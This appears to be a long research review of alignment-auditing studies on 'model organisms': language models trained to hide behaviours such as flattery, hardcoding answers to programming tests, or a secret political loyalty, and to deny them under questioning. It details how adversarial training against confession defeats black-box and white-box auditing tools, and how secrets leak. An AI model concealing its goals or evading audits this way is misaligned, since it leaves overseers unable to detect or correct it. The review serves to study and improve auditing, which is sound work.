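If this reconstruction is right, genuine confessions were rare only because the behaviour was rare. The model confessed in 21 of the 22 runs where it had something to confess, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that honesty training produces mostly hallucinated confessions and few genuine ones. The method still doesn't work, though, because the model also confessed in 89% of the runs in which it ignored the instruction. With only 22 runs in the first row, the 95% interval for that row's confession rate is about 78% to 99%, so the two rates are indistinguishable. An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing from a confession about whether the model is acting on its secret.

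A confession is some evidence that the prompt contains an encoded instruction. After self-report training, the model confessed in at least 55% of the runs in which it ignored an instruction, about twice its rate on prompts that had none, so it apparently still detects the encoded text. Some of these confessions aren't clearly false. "Yes" is a defensible answer when the model is asked whether it is operating under a side objective, since the prompt contains one, but it is wrong when the question is whether the model followed an encoded instruction in its last reply.

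The earlier correction for false confessions therefore fails here. With r = 58.52% and f = 27.68%, the formula gives a real leak rate of about 43%, although the model followed its instruction in only 8% of cases. Comparing prompts with and without the instruction removes the confessions that the model would make anyway, but not those that the instruction causes even when the model doesn't follow it. Researchers can exclude these only by retesting possession on the same runs in which they ask for a confession.

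### Ordinary training also erases the secret

To test whether honesty training was to blame, Basani and colleagues retrained the original model on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday requests and answers. Alpaca serves as a control because it doesn't teach honesty. Training on 500 examples cut the share of instructions the model followed from 81.8% to about 8%, and training on more examples brought no meaningful recovery.

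The model both followed its instruction and confessed in about 4.4% of runs. If that is again a share of all runs with an instruction, it confessed in roughly half of the runs in which it kept the behaviour. Training on Alpaca taught it nothing about honesty, so ordinary training seems to have weakened both the denial and the behaviour.

The main effect occurs in a 70-billion-parameter model, not a small one. The researchers also tried two remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, where the secret was weaker from the start. Even before the honesty training, this smaller model followed no more than about half of its instructions, so it would fail the possession test that Kane and colleagues used.

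The first remedy was to give the adapters more capacity, with ranks from 8 to 256. The behaviour still collapsed at every rank, and at rank 256 the model falsely confessed on 53.1% of the prompts without an instruction. The second remedy was to merge the secret's adapter into the model's own weights and train a fresh adapter for honesty. The model then followed 5.1% of its instructions, down from 29.0%, so it kept about 18% of its original behaviour. The larger model kept 10% after self-report training. The set-ups differ too much for a fair comparison of sizes, but these results are not evidence that small models forget more.

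Losing the ability to decode Base64 can't fully explain why the model seemed to lose its secret habit, because a model with nothing to decode also revealed its forbidden word after training. Basani and colleagues trained a guessing-game model, whose forbidden word was "smile", on 4,000 Alpaca examples. They then gave it 200 prompts designed to draw out the word, and it said "smile" in response to 175 of them.

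However, the 175 failures shouldn't count as successful extractions of a secret, because an ordinary model would presumably also say "smile" when that is the natural answer. The test shows that the model had stopped avoiding the word, but not whether it still treated "smile" as its secret. Asking it for a hint about its word, as in the original possession test, would show whether it did.

In reply to a reader, the researchers also retrained a model that had learned from invented documents to flatter users. It flattered in 22 of 25 replies before self-report training and in none afterwards, while confessions rose from one to four, all of which the researchers judged to be hallucinated. The flattery may have disappeared partly because the model's style changed. The training examples are short factual answers, half of them wrong, and such short answers leave little room for flattery. When the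 user asked what year the Berlin Wall fell, for example, the retrained model replied only "1985". Li and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in GPT-4.1, whose short answers after the training hurt its test scores until they told it to reason step by step. Asking the flattery model for long replies would be an easy way to check whether it still flatters.

### Why the secret is so easy to lose

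One commenter, who had worked on the original gender models, found the forgetting unsurprising. All the secrets in these experiments were new additions to the model. Obeying Base64 instructions doesn't help it predict Alpaca answers, so the second round of training doesn't reward the habit and may overwrite it. The commenter expected a secret that changes an existing belief to last longer.

Basani and colleagues then tried a model that its developers had trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. After Alpaca training, the false belief appeared in 29% of 48 answers, down from 77%. In a second version of the model, it fell from 75% to 31%. Both models still expressed the belief about 40% as often as before, while the encoded-instruction model kept far less of its habit. This fits the commenter's prediction, but the researchers think the main reason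 may be that these models have a different base, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The commenter also suspected that part of the drop came from mismatched data. If the Alpaca answers are unlike anything the model would write itself, training it to imitate them has to change its weights considerably. Training it on its own answers to the same requests might do less harm. This explanation seems more plausible for the Sheeran models than for the encoded-instruction model, whose training on its secret already included 430,000 examples of Alpaca chat.

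Further training can erode a trained behaviour even when the model wrote the training answers itself. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes further training two versions of Qwen3 32B, both with a trained alignment behaviour, on generic examples that the model had answered itself. The behaviour faded in both versions, while their scores on a science test recovered. It faded much less in the version that had gone through an extra training stage before the final fine-tuning. How long a behaviour lasts therefore seems to depend on how deeply the original training instils it, as well as on later training.

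Some of the false confessions may come from the base model. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confesses to some AuditBench behaviours up to 20% of the time, whereas Cooney and colleagues measured at most 2.5% for two Qwen models of 27 billion parameters. The secrecy training had taught the encoded-instruction model to deny everything, and further training may have partly restored Llama's tendency to confess falsely. But the encoded-instruction model's false-confession rates of 28% and 52% are well above the ordinary Llama's, so the honesty training probably added to them. The two studies used different questions, and putting the same 15 follow-up questions to the ordinary Llama would show how much the honesty training added. A less error-prone base model would also make the confessions easier to interpret.

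Basani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned model organisms are too fragile for testing auditing methods that involve fine-tuning. They briefly tried steering as an alternative because it doesn't change the weights. Steering produced no genuine confessions, and it produced false ones on up to 12% of 400 prompts without an instruction.

Another option is to leave the acting model unchanged and question a retrained copy about the acting model's transcripts. When Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, the copy detected hidden objectives nearly as well as the fully retrained model but recovered fewer details. However, the copy could read each objective in the prompt. A copy of a model organism has to retrieve the secret from its own weights, and the retraining may have erased it.

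### Secrets that are older than the concealment

Honesty training may work better on models that learned to conceal facts after learning the facts themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* studies Chinese models that know about events such as the Tiananmen Square protests but often refuse to discuss them or give false accounts. Nobody planted these facts for an experiment. If retraining damages the censorship, the facts can remain, whereas in the encoded-instruction model the habit and its denial were both recent additions.

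The researchers also scored the content of the answers by asking 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics and checking the replies against more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model. Over ten answers to each question, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% afterwards. The training examples had nothing to do with the sensitive topics, and the model could hardly have guessed so many facts, so it must have known them already. This is better evidence of knowledge than a "yes", which a model can say without knowing anything.

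A confession can be unreliable when it consists only of a yes. Before any retraining, the researchers asked the same eight-billion-parameter model whether its last answer had contained false or biased statements, and it said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

A commenter who had worked with such models reported that generic Alpaca training was about as effective on them as honesty training, and took this as a sign that censorship is brittle too. In the published results, Alpaca training did make the models more truthful, but honesty data worked better. When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek, another censored model, the improvement disappeared. They suggest that the original answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values. If so, the gain didn't come simply from further training weakening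 the censorship.

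## The same tools on secrets that are better kept

Comparing a leaky model with one that keeps the same secret better tests the leakage explanation more directly than the other comparisons described earlier, and AuditBench allows this on a large scale. Earlier auditing games tested tools on only a handful of hand-built models. As *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes, that is too few to tell whether a tool works generally or just happens to suit the way a particular model was built.

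### Four versions of each secret

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gives 56 models. Thirteen of the behaviours, such as flattery and inventing citations, are the ones Kane and colleagues screened in smaller models. In the fourteenth, the model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. All 56 models play the fictional assistant PRISM-4.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents. For each behaviour, a Claude model wrote 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown that behaviour. The other half learned from 3,000 conversations in which a version of Claude trained only to be helpful acted out the behaviour. The researchers mixed these with 3,000 ordinary ones. These models learned to predict only the assistant's side of each conversation.

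The researchers then trained every model adversarially not to confess. To produce the data, they had one model attack another that was playing PRISM-4 under a system prompt. The attacks included direct questions, role-play, tricks and prefilled openings. A third model then rewrote any confessions, as described earlier.

Half of the models simply learned to imitate the rewritten replies, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other half had KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. For a reply y to a prompt x, let

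r = log [ p(y | x) after training / p(y | x) before training ]

so that r is positive if training has made the reply more likely. KTO increases σ(β(r − z)) for acceptable replies and σ(β(z − r)) for confessions. Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, z is a reference level, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how quickly the pressure levels off. With SFT, a confession becomes less likely only because other replies become more likely.

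Both kinds of training also included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, to keep the model from losing the behaviour as it stopped confessing. The models trained on documents therefore also saw some example conversations.

### How often the models confess

Sheshadri and colleagues count a reply as a confession if the model describes its actual hidden behaviour in response to a prompt unrelated to that behaviour. Displaying the behaviour doesn't count, so a model that flatters the user when asked about its hidden goals hasn't confessed, although the flattery is a good clue for the auditor.

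According to a post published with the benchmark, before any secrecy training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of held-out prompts and the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%, respectively. SFT also reduced confessions, but by less.

The 51% is unsurprising. These models had been trained on thousands of descriptions of what PRISM-4 does, and had not yet been trained to withhold that information when asked about PRISM-4's peculiarities. The brief for the documents did specify that PRISM-4 denies its quirk, but training on documents about a denial evidently isn't enough to make a model deny things. The example conversations contained no descriptions of the quirk, because the model that wrote them was instructed never to acknowledge it.

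The researchers later found a fault in the KTO data. In 11.2% of the training pairs, on average, the reply to be imitated was a message from the user, so some models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. The worst affected model did this in 66.3% of replies to a set of test prompts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. That model's rate fell to 0.6%. The fault matters because user persona sampling has the model write the user's messages, which the faulty data had trained some models to do. The audit results below come from the corrected models, but the confession rates of 2% and 1% predate the correction.

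### The audits

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial Anthropic model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits its ten guesses. By default, the agent can set system prompts and hold conversations of several turns. The researchers compared this default agent with twelve others that each had one additional tool:

- Four agents had a black-box tool: prefilling, user persona sampling, text completion, or transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing agent that had already questioned the model.
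- Three had a scaffolded version of prefilling, persona sampling or text completion, in which a helper model writes the prompts.
- Five had a white-box tool: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles, or one of two kinds of steering.

With 16 runs for each of the 13 configurations on each of the 56 models, that makes 11,648 audits.

| | Easiest group | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour learned from | Documents | Conversations |
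| Secrecy training | SFT | KTO |
| Confession rate before secrecy training | About 51% | About 9% |
| Average audit success | 51.3% | 22.2% |
| Best tool | 86.6% | No more than 2.1 points above the default agent |

Most tools, including the white-box ones, helped on the easiest group, but 9 of the 12 did worse than no tool on the hardest group. A tool's advantage on a leaky model is therefore very weak evidence of its advantage on a model that keeps the same secret better.

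Sheshadri and colleagues think that tools often hurt on the hardest models because they distract the agent. Nine of the twelve tools scored below the default agent, but this is weak evidence for their view. Each tool had 224 audits in this group (14 models with 16 runs each), so 2.1 points is about five audits, and chance could produce a difference of up to about 8 points between two equally good configurations. All twelve tools are also compared with the same default score. If the 13 configurations were equally good, the default agent would rank among the top four 31% of the time (4/13). The results are compatible with the tools having no effect on this group, or adding a few points.

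### Tools that match the training

Text completion helps show why a tool can work well on one group of models and not on another. It uses raw text with no chat formatting, and a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 learned its secret in this format. All of its training against confession took place in chats, so it has had little practice withholding the secret in a document. In one check, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the models only the word "Dear" to continue.

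Training on documents leaves a trace that text completion picks up, much as in the unprompted recitals of training text described earlier. Text completion is therefore a sensible tool for any model whose developer suspects that it was trained on text about its own misbehaviour. A model that learned to misbehave by being rewarded for it would have no such documents to continue, so the tool's score on AuditBench's document-trained models is a poor guide to how well it would work on such a model.

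User persona sampling can exploit a similar match. The default agent rarely discovered the models' habit of giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded persona sampling, the agent found the habit in 15 of 16 audits of a model trained on documents and in all 16 audits of a model trained on conversations. When made to write the user's messages, the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried claiming different employers and saw the favouritism. The model trained on conversations had never been trained to predict users' messages, so it presumably inferred what its users were like from the replies it was trained to give.

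When very different tools all find a secret, the secret was probably easy to find. On the model trained on documents to be sceptical about AI regulation, and with SFT against confession, the default agent succeeded in none of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 3 with sparse autoencoders, 5 with steering towards confession, 14 with activation oracles and 16 with scaffolded persona sampling. A developer who tested only activation oracles, and only on this model, would have rated them very highly.

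### How much of the fall is due to leakage

The easiest and hardest groups differ in both secrecy training and the source of the behaviour, so the fall from 51.3% to 22.2% can't be attributed to secrecy training alone. Comparing SFT with KTO while keeping the source the same is the better test of leakage, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that models are harder to audit after KTO. They also report that models trained on documents are easier to audit than models trained on conversations, though after KTO both confess at nearly the same low rate.

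Confessions may still contribute to that second difference. Over fifty independent questions, a confession rate of 1% produces at least one confession in 39% of audits, and a rate of 2% in 64%. These figures can't be quite right for AuditBench, because an agent that recognised every confession would then succeed in at least 39% of audits of the hardest group, and the average was 22.2%. Perhaps a few models do most of the confessing, or most confessions need a prefilled opening. Even so, a small difference in confession rates could explain a sizeable difference in audit success.

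Wang and colleagues, who studied the damaged baking models, have evidence from a different set of secrets that supports the same conclusion. They trained models to make biased medical judgements, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and had an agent look for the bias. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often a black-box audit found it (a correlation of 0.79).

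#### Behaviours that anyone can see

The default agent reliably finds flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through plain conversation. An agent that always found these three of the 14 behaviours and no others would score 21.4%, close to the 22.2% average of the hardest group.

The real results are surely less neat, since the agent will sometimes miss an obvious behaviour and find an obscure one by chance. But the calculation suggests that on the hardest models, most successes could come from behaviours that training against confession cannot conceal. A tool can add nothing for a behaviour that the default agent already finds every time, so reporting uplift separately for the other 11 behaviours would be more informative.

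The 56 models also differ in how strongly they show their behaviour. If KTO or training on conversations also made a behaviour weaker, the agent would have less to notice, and success would fall without any improvement in secrecy. To rule this out, one would compare an SFT model and a KTO model that have the same secret behaviour and show it equally often.

#### Tuning and effort

The researchers chose settings for their tools, such as how strongly to steer, using 12 models trained with SFT not to confess. These 12, which include the model sceptical about AI regulation, are also among the 28 models in the SFT results. Some of the decline under KTO may therefore come from settings that suit the SFT models. Choosing the settings again on a few KTO models would show how much of the decline this explains.

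The scaffolded tools also had an advantage because they let the agent try more prompts with less work. One call sends the model 20 or 100 prompts, and the replies don't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. The default agent has to write each question itself. A fairer baseline would give it a helper that writes 100 ordinary questions at a time, but AuditBench has no such configuration. Part of the uplift from scaffolding on the easier models might come from seeing far more replies. If a model leaks on a small share of prompts, seeing more replies is the kind of help that matters most.

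#### Damage from the training

Training can change how well a tool works without changing how well the model keeps its secret. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models with the same hidden decision rules, this time using a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The first training had reduced the models' chat quality to 85.7% of the original Gemma's, and the retraining restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability, which fits the earlier results with the baking models.

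This makes it important to know whether KTO damaged AuditBench's models. After correcting the data, Sheshadri and colleagues tested three KTO models on four instruction-following benchmarks. The models kept 95.4% of Llama's performance on average, though they sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts about PRISM-4. Serious damage therefore seems unlikely to explain the fall in success. But all three models were trained on documents, and nobody has reported the same check for the models trained on conversations, which are the hardest to audit.

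### Why the white-box tools fell too

On the hardest group, white-box tools didn't hold up better than black-box ones. One might expect them to as the secrecy training improves, since the training against confession didn't target the model's activations, and that expectation is a large part of white-box tools' appeal.

One possible reason is that there was less of a trace to find. Half of the conversations used to plant these behaviours were ordinary chat, and mixing in unrelated data is known to weaken the trace that narrow training leaves. The documents weren't mixed with unrelated data. If so, the white-box tools did well on the models trained on documents because those models leaked internally. A second possibility is that KTO changed the representation of the secret as well as the replies. AuditBench can't distinguish between these two explanations. A third is that the tools worked but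 the agent didn't benefit from them.

#### What the tool shows and what the agent uses

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked their tools without the agent. In one check, they gave all of a tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the secret. In another, a judge that already knew the secret decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it, and they counted the models for which at least 10% of the output was. Some tools that did well on these checks failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

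They give several reasons for the gap. The agent tends to use good tools too little, for instance trying persona sampling five to ten times before going back to ordinary questions. When it can prefill replies, it often chooses an opening that the model would have written anyway. Models steered towards honesty often confess to misbehaviour they don't engage in, and the agent investigates these false leads instead of following more productive ones. With the Petri transcripts, it finds the behaviours that appear in them but misses others that the default agent would have caught.

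Sometimes the agent has the evidence but fails to interpret it. On the model that hardcodes answers to programming tests, sparse autoencoders found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows the secret can see the connection, but the agent had to think of the right hypothesis among many, and it kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

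The gap limits what we can infer about leakage from a falling score. A tool might detect a secret equally well in the SFT and KTO versions of a model, while the agent succeeds only with the SFT version because a stray remark in conversation confirms what the tool suggested. The audit score would then fall even though the tool had not weakened. Comparing the judge's ratings across the two versions would be a better test of the tool itself than comparing the agent's success rates. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, an informal forum post, tries something like this with a tool that describes activations in words. One way of selecting the words did no better than random selection overall, but its performance dropped less under KTO.

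A stronger agent would probably close some of the gap. But AuditBench's models only learned to resist a fixed set of attacks, and *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) reports adversarial stress tests that misled several black-box and white-box tools.

### Tools that lose less

The models in the hardest group still have retrievable secrets. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained a single adapter across hundreds of models with known behaviours, all derived from the same Llama model. When the adapter is attached to one of these models, the model describes its own behaviour. They also attached it to AuditBench's 56 models, which it had not been trained on, and it produced a correct description at least once for 50 of them. Even if all six failures were in the hardest group, it worked at least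 once on 8 of the 14 models there. Some of the correct descriptions may be lucky guesses, particularly for common behaviours such as flattery.

The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits with the adapter as a tool, 53% with the next best tool, and 44% with the best white-box tool. These figures predate the correction of the KTO data, so they can't be compared with the results in the table above.

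The adapter's success may depend partly on how recently the secret was planted. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours that the models never disclosed under direct questioning. When they planted the behaviour in the usual way, so that it was new relative to the model on which they had trained the adapter, the model described it in 22% of replies for one behaviour and 26% for the other. When the behaviour was already present in that model throughout the adapter's training, the rates were 8% and 10%. The secrets were the same in both conditions, so more than half of the tool's success rate depended on the secret being a recent addition.

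*WaXup* (2026) improves on this kind of tool by also training it on models made by averaging other models' weights. The largest gain was on the models trained on conversations with KTO, where correct self-descriptions rose by 7.3 percentage points, or 44%, which implies an increase from about 17% to 24%. The same arithmetic gives a final rate of about 23% for models trained with SFT, whether on conversations or documents. The rates are similar across the three groups, as one would hope for a tool that doesn't rely on leakage. The comparison leaves out the models trained on documents with KTO, which *WaXup* treats as the most challenging group, although Sheshadri and colleagues find the models trained on conversations with KTO the most robust. The better descriptions may not help an agent, given the gap between tool and agent.

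### The 14-billion-parameter versions

Sheshadri and colleagues also planted the behaviours in Qwen3 14B, using the same methods and data, and released these smaller models for other researchers. They measured how strongly the models show their behaviours and how often they confess, and report that both came out as intended. However, Kane and colleagues screened 13 of these models and found that only 7 clearly showed their behaviour. The main audits all used the Llama models, so AuditBench shows how tools fare when a 70-billion-parameter model keeps its secret better, but has no matching audits for the smaller one. A natural next step would be to run the same 13 configurations on both, leaving out the Qwen models that fail the behaviour check.

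## What changes with model size

Leakage can grow with model size, at least when the secret is in the prompt rather than the weights. Holtzman and West had models write stories while holding a secret word, then tested whether a reader could match the stories to the words. Stories from Llama models with three and eight billion parameters gave the reader no detectable information about the word. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the reader matched correctly in 84% of trials, where chance is 50%. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy rose from 59% at four billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if small models leaked more because of their size.

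### Matching stories to words

Holtzman and West used 15 words, such as "violin", "patience" and "invoice", which make 105 pairs. For each pair, they asked the reader which of the two stories went with each word and showed the stories in both orders, which gives 420 trials per model. Using both orders cancels any preference for the first story. With a single order, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time.

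A forced choice can detect traces of a word that are too faint for anyone to name it. With up to 20 guesses at GPT-5.4's word, the reader succeeded in only 1 of 30 trials. In the forced choice, the reader was right 42% of the time, significantly below chance.

A score below chance is informative because anyone who knows that the reader tends to be wrong can reverse its answers. If the reader is right with probability a, and errs equally often in both directions, each answer carries

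1 + a·log₂(a) + (1 − a)·log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about which story goes with the word. This is zero at 50% and grows equally on either side. For Llama 4 Maverick, whose stories the reader matched in 79% of trials, it is about 0.26 bits.

Scores were lowest when a stronger instruction told the model to avoid any theme, imagery or wording associated with its word. Six of the seven leading models then scored between 9% and 30%. One model hiding "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. A story written to hide "violin" avoids music, but the other story in the pair wasn't written to avoid it, so the reader picks that one. GPT-5.4 scored 8.8%, or about 0.57 bits per answer, so it gave away more than twice as much by trying to hide the word as Llama 4 did in its ordinary stories.

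Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse when given the stronger instruction. The story hiding the word "lighthouse" was set in a hospital waiting room, so someone who had read the others could work out the word. Holtzman and West suggest that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, and that the word then shifts the model's choices toward or away from it.

An auditor can exploit this avoidance only with a candidate word in mind. In open guessing, the reader named the secret word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The stronger instruction therefore helps hide the secret from an auditor who has no idea what it is, but may help reveal it to one who is choosing from a short list.

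An average near 50% can also come from leaks in opposite directions that cancel out. With GPT-5.4's stories, the reader was always right about "entropy" and always wrong about "bracket". Scores for individual words would show whether the small Llama models leak nothing or write towards some words and away from others.

### Why the small models scored at chance

Small models may have scored lower because they were weak readers. By default, each model read its own stories, so a three-billion-parameter model that can't recognise a story about a violin would score 50% however obvious the story was. Reading ability matters, since Claude Opus 4.6 matched 87% of DeepSeek's stories and DeepSeek matched 78%. Holtzman and West gave outside readers the stories from their five main models. Having Opus read the small models' stories too would show how much of the rise with size comes from better reading.

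The size comparison has other weaknesses. The three Llama models come from different releases (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so they differ in training as well as size. The Gemma models are better evidence because they all come from one release. Judging by the number of trials, each model wrote only one story per word, so the score at each size rests on 15 stories, and the 420 trials are far from independent. Chance could easily explain the gap between 59% and 50%, but probably not the gap between 59% and 84%.

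Another possibility is that the small models ignored the word. A model that doesn't use its secret can't leak it, so a low score may mean that the model never really held the secret, rather than that it kept the secret well. Holtzman and West's explanation of the trend is compatible with this. They think that larger models attend better to the system prompt over a long text, and that they can write a wider variety of stories, so the word can affect which of several similar options they choose. Leakage is also low when the task itself allows few options. Asked for a short joke, Opus wrote the same one about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and no model's jokes leaked.

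Research on semantic leakage shows small models ignoring part of the prompt. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for irrelevant information in a prompt that affects what a model writes. That study tested 13 models but did not compare small ones. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) then tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models completed sentences such as "She saw a...", with or without a preceding sentence about the colour of a house. Smilga counted a leak if mentioning the colour brought the continuation closer to it in meaning, so a score of 50% means no leakage.

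One of Smilga's two similarity measures gave leak rates on colour prompts of 61%, 72%, 77% and 73%, from the smallest model to the largest. The three-billion-parameter model's high score comes mostly from repeating words from the prompt. The smallest model often gave the same continuation regardless of the colour, such as that she saw a tree in the yard, while the largest wrote something different for each colour. Nobody had told these models to hide anything, so the smallest one's low score can't be a sign of secrecy.

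Holtzman and West's experiment includes a condition in which the model learns its word but isn't told to hide it, which could show whether a model is hiding the word or just not using it. Four of the five main models scored 97–100% in this condition, so they clearly used the word. Telling the models not to reveal it lowered three of those four scores by 20 to 27 percentage points. Opus scored 78% with or without the instruction. If the small Llama models score 50% even without the instruction, their results are not evidence of how well they keep secrets. If they score 90% without it and 50% with it, they keep secrets better than Opus does.

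The explanation based on attention to the prompt wouldn't apply to a trained secret, because the model doesn't have to retrieve it from the prompt. In Holtzman and West's experiment, every model leaked the word more when it was in the user's message, where it was presumably more prominent than in the system prompt. A planted secret may be more or less prominent than a word in either place, depending on how the model was trained.

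### Stating a secret and letting it show

None of the stories contained the secret word, so the trend with size concerns only how the word influenced the writing. Stating a secret outright is a different failure, and its rate may change with size in the opposite direction. If limited capacity causes models to state their secrets, larger models should do so less often. But a secret influences the writing only if the model uses it, and larger models may use it more. A measure that counts both kinds of leak could therefore rise, fall or stay level as models grow, depending on the questions asked.

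The kind of secret affects which questions reveal it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, where the secrets are numbers, requests for lists of numbers drew out most of the information, and open-ended prompts drew out almost none. Cheaper models were also not consistently safer in these tests. GPT-5.4 nano resisted well, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite revealed the first of eight digits 93% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

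Even outright disclosure may not fall with size if the secret is a trained habit, because a model must be able to describe the habit to disclose it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested whether six Llama and Gemma models could detect changes that researchers made to their activations. All the models with more than one billion parameters did better than chance, and the ability generally increased with size, though not at every step. A small model may therefore fail to disclose a habit because it can't observe the habit.

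### A trained loyalty at three sizes

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) is the closest comparison for planted secrets. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encourage the user to act. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

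All three models had the secret loyalty to about the same degree. It appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 test conversations per model, from the smallest to the largest. The language model that wrote these conversations was not one of those that wrote the training data. The three models almost never showed the loyalty when the conversation was about another politician, and their replies in ordinary chats stayed close to those of the original models. Few other comparisons of model sizes include as many checks.

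Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and having the model write the user's messages. They used ten prompts per technique at each level of the auditor's knowledge, and the model answered each prompt three times. A judge model flagged replies that appeared to reveal the loyalty, and the researchers checked each flagged reply by hand. The table gives the number of confirmed replies out of 150.

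| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What activates the loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Who the politician is | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) | 9 (6.0%) |
| Both the activation condition and the politician | 7 (4.7%) | 20 (13.3%) | 25 (16.7%) |

The untrained versions of the three models revealed no such loyalty at any level, so the detections aren't false confessions. The smallest model didn't leak more than the others. An auditor with full knowledge extracted more from the larger models, perhaps because they can describe their behaviour better.

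The smallest and largest models differ by 12 percentage points in the last row. If all the replies were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about 5 to 19 points. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, there would be only 50 independent replies per model, and the interval would reach almost to zero. Lamerton and Roger leave this row out of their main comparison because an auditor who already knows both the politician and the condition is confirming a secret rather than finding one.

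#### What 30 replies can establish

Each technique has only 30 replies for each model and level of knowledge. If none of them reveals the loyalty, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. Combining the five techniques lowers that limit to about 2%, but the three models could still differ considerably over a long audit.

Small samples also make it hard to compare model sizes. Suppose a technique works on one model 10% of the time. With 30 replies from each model, it would have to work about 40% of the time on another model for a standard test to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate with the same reliability takes about 430 independent replies per model. This fits Lamerton and Roger's assessment that no model is clearly the easiest to detect when the auditor knows only the politician. Minder and colleagues similarly found no consistent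 difference between models.

The scoring is also strict. A reply counts only if it names the politician, describes the kind of user who activates the loyalty, and says that the model encourages extreme actions. A model that only named the politician would score zero, although the name would be a valuable clue to an auditor who knew nothing. If the small model leaked more partial clues like this, the table wouldn't show it.

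#### When the untrained model looks loyal

The untrained models were a less useful baseline in longer audits by Petri, the automated auditing agent. When Petri had full knowledge, it got the trained 1.5-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter models to show the loyalty in 40%, 50% and 40% of 20 audits each. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model produced loyal-looking replies in 70%. The planted behaviour is to help a user with something harmful, and a small model with weak safeguards probably does that often anyway.

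With 20 audits of each model, the difference between 40% and 70% could be due to chance. But a researcher who audited only the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model would have counted eight successful detections, even though the untrained model shows the same behaviour at least as often. If such false detections are more common in small models, a comparison without untrained controls at every size will make small models look leakier than they are.

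### Lying, detection and forgetting at different sizes

Other research compares the honesty of models of different sizes, which is related to secret-keeping but not the same. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates what a model believes from what it says under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Some of the drop in honesty may occur because models that know more facts can lie about more of them. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) used prompts that give the model no obvious reason to deceive. Larger models tended to deceive less, though size accounted for only about a third of the variation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that larger open models are more accurate but not consistently more honest.

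These studies mostly compare models from different developers, whose training may matter more than their size. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often 12 models' written reasoning faithfully reflects what influenced their answers, and size explained only 7% of the variation. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and OLMo, scored 56% and 81%, while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 57%. Size may therefore have an effect within a family that doesn't show up when families are mixed, but this is weak evidence because the two OLMo models come from slightly different releases.

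Auditing tools may work better on larger models. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested a lie detector on Llama models of four sizes. The chance that it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement rose from 98.1% at one billion parameters to 99.5% at 70 billion. Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend, but only for lies requested in a prompt, and they caution that it may not hold for lies a model has been trained to tell.

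Shenoy and colleagues tested trained secrets in models of different sizes, with and without their introspection adapter. Without it, models of every size described their behaviour less than 10% of the time. With it, larger models did better, even though the rate of unprompted disclosure stayed level across sizes. One would not expect this pattern if small models leaked more or if tools depended on leakage.

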